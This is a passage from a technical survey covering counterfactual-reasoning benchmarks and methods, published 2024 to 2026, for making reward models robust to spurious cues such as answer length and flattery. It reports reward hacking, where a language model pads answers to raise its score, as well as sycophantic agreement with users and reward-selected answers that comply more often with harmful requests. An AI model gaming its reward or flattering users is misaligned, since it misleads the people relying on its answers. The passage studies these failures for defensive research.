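| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 52.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 71.5% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

OpenAI's models scored no better on counterfactuals over several generations, and a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, beat all of them by more than 25 points. The random forest is unlikely to have learned counterfactual reasoning, and the answers probably follow regularities in how a program generated the questions. If so, a high score on this test would not demonstrate causal reasoning, and a low score is weak evidence against it. The prompt given to the commercial models also asked for a one-word answer, which may have lowered the scores of those that did not reason first. The paper's subtitle, "A Case Study in the Challenges of Procedural Generation",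 also refers to the way such tests are made.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks for open-ended answers about what would follow from a hypothetical change, instead of using fixed question templates. Of six recent models, GPT-5.5 had the highest final score (64.6), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.1). The paper attributes their lead to answers that were causally coherent and covered enough of the consequences. Such questions are closer to what people ask, but a good answer draws on background knowledge, so the scores cannot separate reasoning from recall. The scores also depend on a judgement of what a good answer contains, since nobody can observe what would have happened.

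Another approach is to change existing problems so that a memorised answer no longer fits. *Better Think Thrice* describes one such benchmark, RE-IMAGINE, which generates variants at all three of Pearl's levels. The paper itself proposes checking whether a model's answers remain consistent with one another under hypothetical interventions. This can expose a model that ignores the intervention, but it can miss one that is consistently wrong. With the two coins, a model's answers could all be based on X driving Y, and they would agree with one another even if Y drove X.

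## Augmented preference data for reward models, 2024 to 2026

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Like a model trained on film reviews, the reward model can learn to favor anything that tends to accompany better answers, such as length, bullet points or agreement with the user. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training on edited answers, and by using penalties and network designs based on the same causal ideas.

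### From preferences to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. If y_w scores 2 points higher, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If y_w scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

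Suppose the longer answer wins 70 of 100 comparisons because writers who know more about a subject also write more about it. A reward model that used only length would fit these data best by scoring the longer answer log(70/30), or about 0.85, points higher. A model that also measures quality would give length less weight but, as in Kaushik and colleagues' regression, would still give it some if it measured quality imperfectly.

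Raters can add to the problem by favouring answers that flatter them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a causal graph with an arrow directly from the spurious attribute to the recorded preference. When raters favour flattery, it is a cause of the label, and is spurious only because it is not a reliable sign of the quality developers want. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not remove this effect.

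Developers then usually train the language model π to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this training and KL measures how far π has moved from it. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.85 points multiplies the odds of a long answer, compared with an equally good short one, by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800.

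Training a language model to maximize a reward model's score is an intervention on the answers. The comparisons recorded how often raters preferred answers that happened to be long, but the language model makes answers long because length raises the score. If the extra length is only padding, the score rises without the answers improving, which researchers call reward hacking.

### One question and its edited answers

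*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) aims to teach a reward model which attributes make an answer good, without having to list the irrelevant ones. The method starts with about 60,000 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes of a good answer and lists features that strengthen or weaken each one. It then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute and the rejected answer to be better on one, and is instructed to change nothing else. A further prompt checks each rewrite.

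One user asked for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet. The rejected answer has a similar table with less explanation and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes.

| Kind of pair | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
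|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Global warming | Preferred | Rejected | First is better |
| Accuracy lowered | Global warming | Preferred | Copy in which the gases "make the sky brighter" | First is better |
| Format lowered | Global warming | Preferred | Copy with the table run together as plain text | First is better |
| Completeness raised | Global warming | Rejected, plus how the gases trap heat | Rejected | First is better |
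| Unrelated question | How do I boil an egg? | Preferred | Rejected | Tie |
| Unrelated question, edited answer | How do I boil an egg? | Preferred | Copy in which the gases "make the sky brighter" | Tie |
| Matched content | Global warming | Preferred | Rejected, rewritten with the same content in its own style | Tie |
| Paraphrase | Global warming | Preferred | Its paraphrase | Tie |

(The egg question is invented. The last two rows show how variants of the method would treat the same answers.)

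The ties are needed because editing one attribute often changes others. The more complete version of the rejected answer is also longer, so the edited pairs could themselves train the reward model to favour length. When the question is about eggs, both answers are useless, so labelling them a tie trains the model to ignore their differences in length and style.

An ordinarily trained reward model then filters the new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues keep a pair only if the probability this model gives differs from the intended one by more than 0.2, where the intended probability is 1 for the better answer and 0.5 for a tie. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original. For the Bradley-Terry version of the reward model, the loss is

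−Σ log σ(r_w − r_l) − λ · Σ ½[log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

The first sum covers the original and edited pairs with a better answer, and the second covers the ties. A tied pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.78 when they differ by 0.85. (The paper prints an extra minus sign in the second sum, which would push the scores of tied answers apart.)

Gemini's edits isolate individual attributes less well than the method assumes. To make the preferred answer less clear, it deleted the sentence about gases trapping heat, although it had also listed such explanations under completeness. To make the answer less concise, it added that cleared land reflects sunlight back and that this causes warming. This contradicted the answer's existing statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but the edit passed the check.

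Gemini also selects which attributes count as causal. The paper gives formatting as a typical spurious attribute, but Gemini reasonably treated it as part of quality here because the user had asked for a table. A fixed list of spurious attributes would miss this. However, if Gemini misidentifies what makes an answer good, the reward model will learn the same mistake.

The unrelated questions have a further weakness. A reward model could compute

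score = relevance × (quality + length)

This gives both answers zero when the question is about eggs, so it satisfies every such tie, but it still rewards length whenever an answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant. The matched-content pairs avoid this problem because they keep the original question, but the language model must copy one answer's content into another without changing its style.

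### Gains and the amount of training data

The main alternative in the tests is a simpler augmentation that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 in their work on robust reward model training. It mixes answers across prompts without editing them, for instance by pairing an answer with one to a different question and marking the relevant one as better. If the relevant answer is longer in half of these pairs, adding 250 of them to the 100 comparisons above makes the longer answer the preferred one in 195 of 350 comparisons. The best extra score for length falls from 0.85 to 0.23, and the factor of 4,800 falls to about 10. Mixing therefore reduces the bias but does not remove it. It also teaches the reward model little about how to tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one when both are relevant.

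Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, RewardBench and reWordBench. RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better answer higher in chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as adding quotation marks, paraphrasing, or writing "# bad" after each line of the better program. The reWordBench data were not public, so the researchers rebuilt them. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that read both answers together.

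| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| With answers mixed across prompts | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| With edits and ties by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| With edits and ties by Gemma-3-27B | – | 85.2% | 67.9% |

The edits made almost no difference on data similar to the training data, but they helped considerably on other data. Much of the gain on RewardBench came from safety questions, where accuracy was 77.5% with the original pairs, 74.7% with mixed answers and 87.1% with edits. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the edits beat mixing on RewardBench by only 1.1 points. With separate Bradley-Terry scores on Gemma-2-9B, mixing did better than the edits on the hardest chat questions (69.2% to 65.8%).

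Every kind of tie tested improved results when added to the edited pairs. Ties using unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties with matched content worked best on reWordBench. This fits the weakness described above, since only matched content and paraphrases train the model to ignore style in relevant answers.

The model trained on original pairs saw about 60,000 examples and the augmented one about 210,000, so comparing them does not control for the amount of training data. The lead over mixing is more convincing because the mixed and edited sets were about the same size. But mixing adds no new text, while the edits add text that draws on Gemini's knowledge of accuracy, safety and reasoning. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, the lead over mixing on reWordBench fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the remaining lead as a sign that the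 causal method contributes something beyond the editing model's knowledge. It may, but a fairer test would compare the augmented model with one trained on the original pairs plus 150,000 more ordinary pairs labeled by Gemini.

They also prove that, in an idealised case with perfect edits, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. However, the proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. Such changes do occur, which is partly why the method includes ties.

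### Penalising an attribute chosen in advance

Wang and colleagues leave the training pairs unchanged and add Veitch and colleagues' invariance penalty to the loss. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by a chosen spurious attribute, such as length. The marginal penalty compares scores across bins, and the conditional penalty does this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

To test for flattery, they used questions that ended with "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm really not sure". In the training data, they put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer 80% of the time and before the rejected one 20% of the time. They trained Llama-3 8B against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and drew 50 answers to each test question. One column of the table shows the share of questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase.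 The other columns come from a separate test on film reviews, in which every positive training review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. These columns show average accuracy over three concepts and the average size of the resulting bias, where zero means none.

| Reward model | Phrase in all 50 answers | Accuracy on film reviews | Bias on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% | 74% | 18.2 |
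| Marginal penalty | 62.6% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% | 59% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty probably worked best against the phrase because the researchers added the phrase according to the label. This is the anti-causal structure, for which Veitch and colleagues' theory recommends the conditional version. The penalty reduced bias on both Yelp and film reviews, but accuracy rose to at least 97% on Yelp reviews and fell by 15 points on film reviews. Wang and colleagues leave explaining this trade-off to later work.

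The user's suggested answer was always correct in this test, so it measures whether a language model overuses a stock phrase, not whether it endorses false beliefs. For length, the researchers report that stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher, and that the resulting language models compared favourably with those trained with an ordinary length penalty.

The method uses the same preference data with and without the penalty, so the amount of data can't explain its gains. But it protects only against attributes that someone has named. The paper states in a footnote that "true" causality here means "the user's belief about what is true".

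### Separating the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid naming the attributes. The reward model turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, then maps these to two shorter lists, z_c and z_nc. Only z_c determines the score. A second predictor is trained to predict the preference from z_nc, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. Other terms in the loss limit how much information each shorter list holds and require the two together to reconstruct the original numbers.

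To test for length bias, the researchers grouped mathematical answers by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for their reward model and 0.09 for one with an invariance penalty on length. The other models in this test mostly preferred shorter answers, so length bias does not always favour long ones.

In the flattery experiment, 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers began with "Sure, here is the response:". At test time, 30% of both did. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%, from 70.6% when it was trained and tested without the phrase. The separated model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. A model with an invariance penalty reached 67.1%. The phrase doesn't express agreement with the user, so this test too concerns a stock opening rather than flattery.

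A label-flipping edit tests more directly whether the score depends on the right feature. Replacing only the final result in correct mathematical solutions with a wrong one lowered the separated model's score in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model.

The reason the design works is less clear. Spurious features such as length and flattery also predict preference in the training data, so forcing everything predictive out of z_nc could push them into z_c, where they would affect the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the right separation is identifiable, but they assume data from several sufficiently varied environments and a representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. The training loss does not use environments. The theorem therefore supports the method less than the tests do, and the tests cover only a few spurious features.

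### Prompts that differ only in a cue

Sycophancy in the stricter sense means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers have also trained language models against it with pairs of prompts that differ only in a biasing cue. One prompt might ask for the capital of Australia, and the other might ask the same question and add "I think it's Sydney". The language model answers the plain prompt, and training then raises the probability of that same answer, y, after the prompt with the cue, x′, by minimising

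−log π(y | x′)

This edit flips an attribute of the question. A program can add or remove the cue without changing anything else, which avoids the difficulty of rewriting an answer. The edit also needs no rater, so a rater's liking for flattery cannot affect it.

This training makes the model consistent but not necessarily correct. If the model answers "Melbourne" when asked for Australia's capital, it learns to give that answer whatever the user suggests. Developers must also choose cues that are irrelevant to the answer. A user who adds "I measured it and got 12 volts" has supplied evidence, and a model trained to ignore such remarks would give worse answers. In Wang and colleagues' questions, the suggestion was always correct, so ignoring it would have discarded useful evidence.

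Training on paired prompts changes the language model but not any reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to agreement, later optimisation against it could restore the language model's tendency to agree with users.

### Results after optimisation

A reward model can do well on a fixed set of answers and fail once answers are optimized for high scores. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred the answer picked by the reward model trained on edits 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. But GPT-4 was told to judge content over style, formatting and length, so ordinary users may judge the answers differently.

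They also counted how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request.

| Candidates per request | Original pairs | Answers mixed across prompts | Edits and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

The model trained on edits had the lowest rate, and its advantage grew with more candidates. But selecting from more candidates made the answers less safe with every reward model, so the edits only slowed the decline. Best-of-N is also a fairly mild form of optimisation, because every candidate comes from the unchanged language model. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a language model on the reward models' scores.

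Yang and colleagues did, using PPO. The table gives the share of mathematical problems that the resulting language models solved.

| Reward model used in training | Same sources as training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| Separated | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |

The reward model that separates causal from other features kept its advantage when language models were trained on its scores, but GoalRM, which does not separate them, achieved most of the same gain. On open-ended dialogue questions from the training source, the language model Qwen3-Max, acting as judge, chose the answers of the model trained on the separated model's scores 55% of the time and those of the model trained on ordinary scores 12% of the time. Two other judge models also rated the separated model's results better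 overall.

InfoRM limits the information that reaches the score but does not divide that information into two parts. As PPO continued, its predicted reward and the share of correct solutions diverged sharply. By then, the language model often wrote incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer. Before PPO, InfoRM had correctly ranked 66.1% of answer pairs from the training sources, only 1.8 percentage points below the ordinary reward model.
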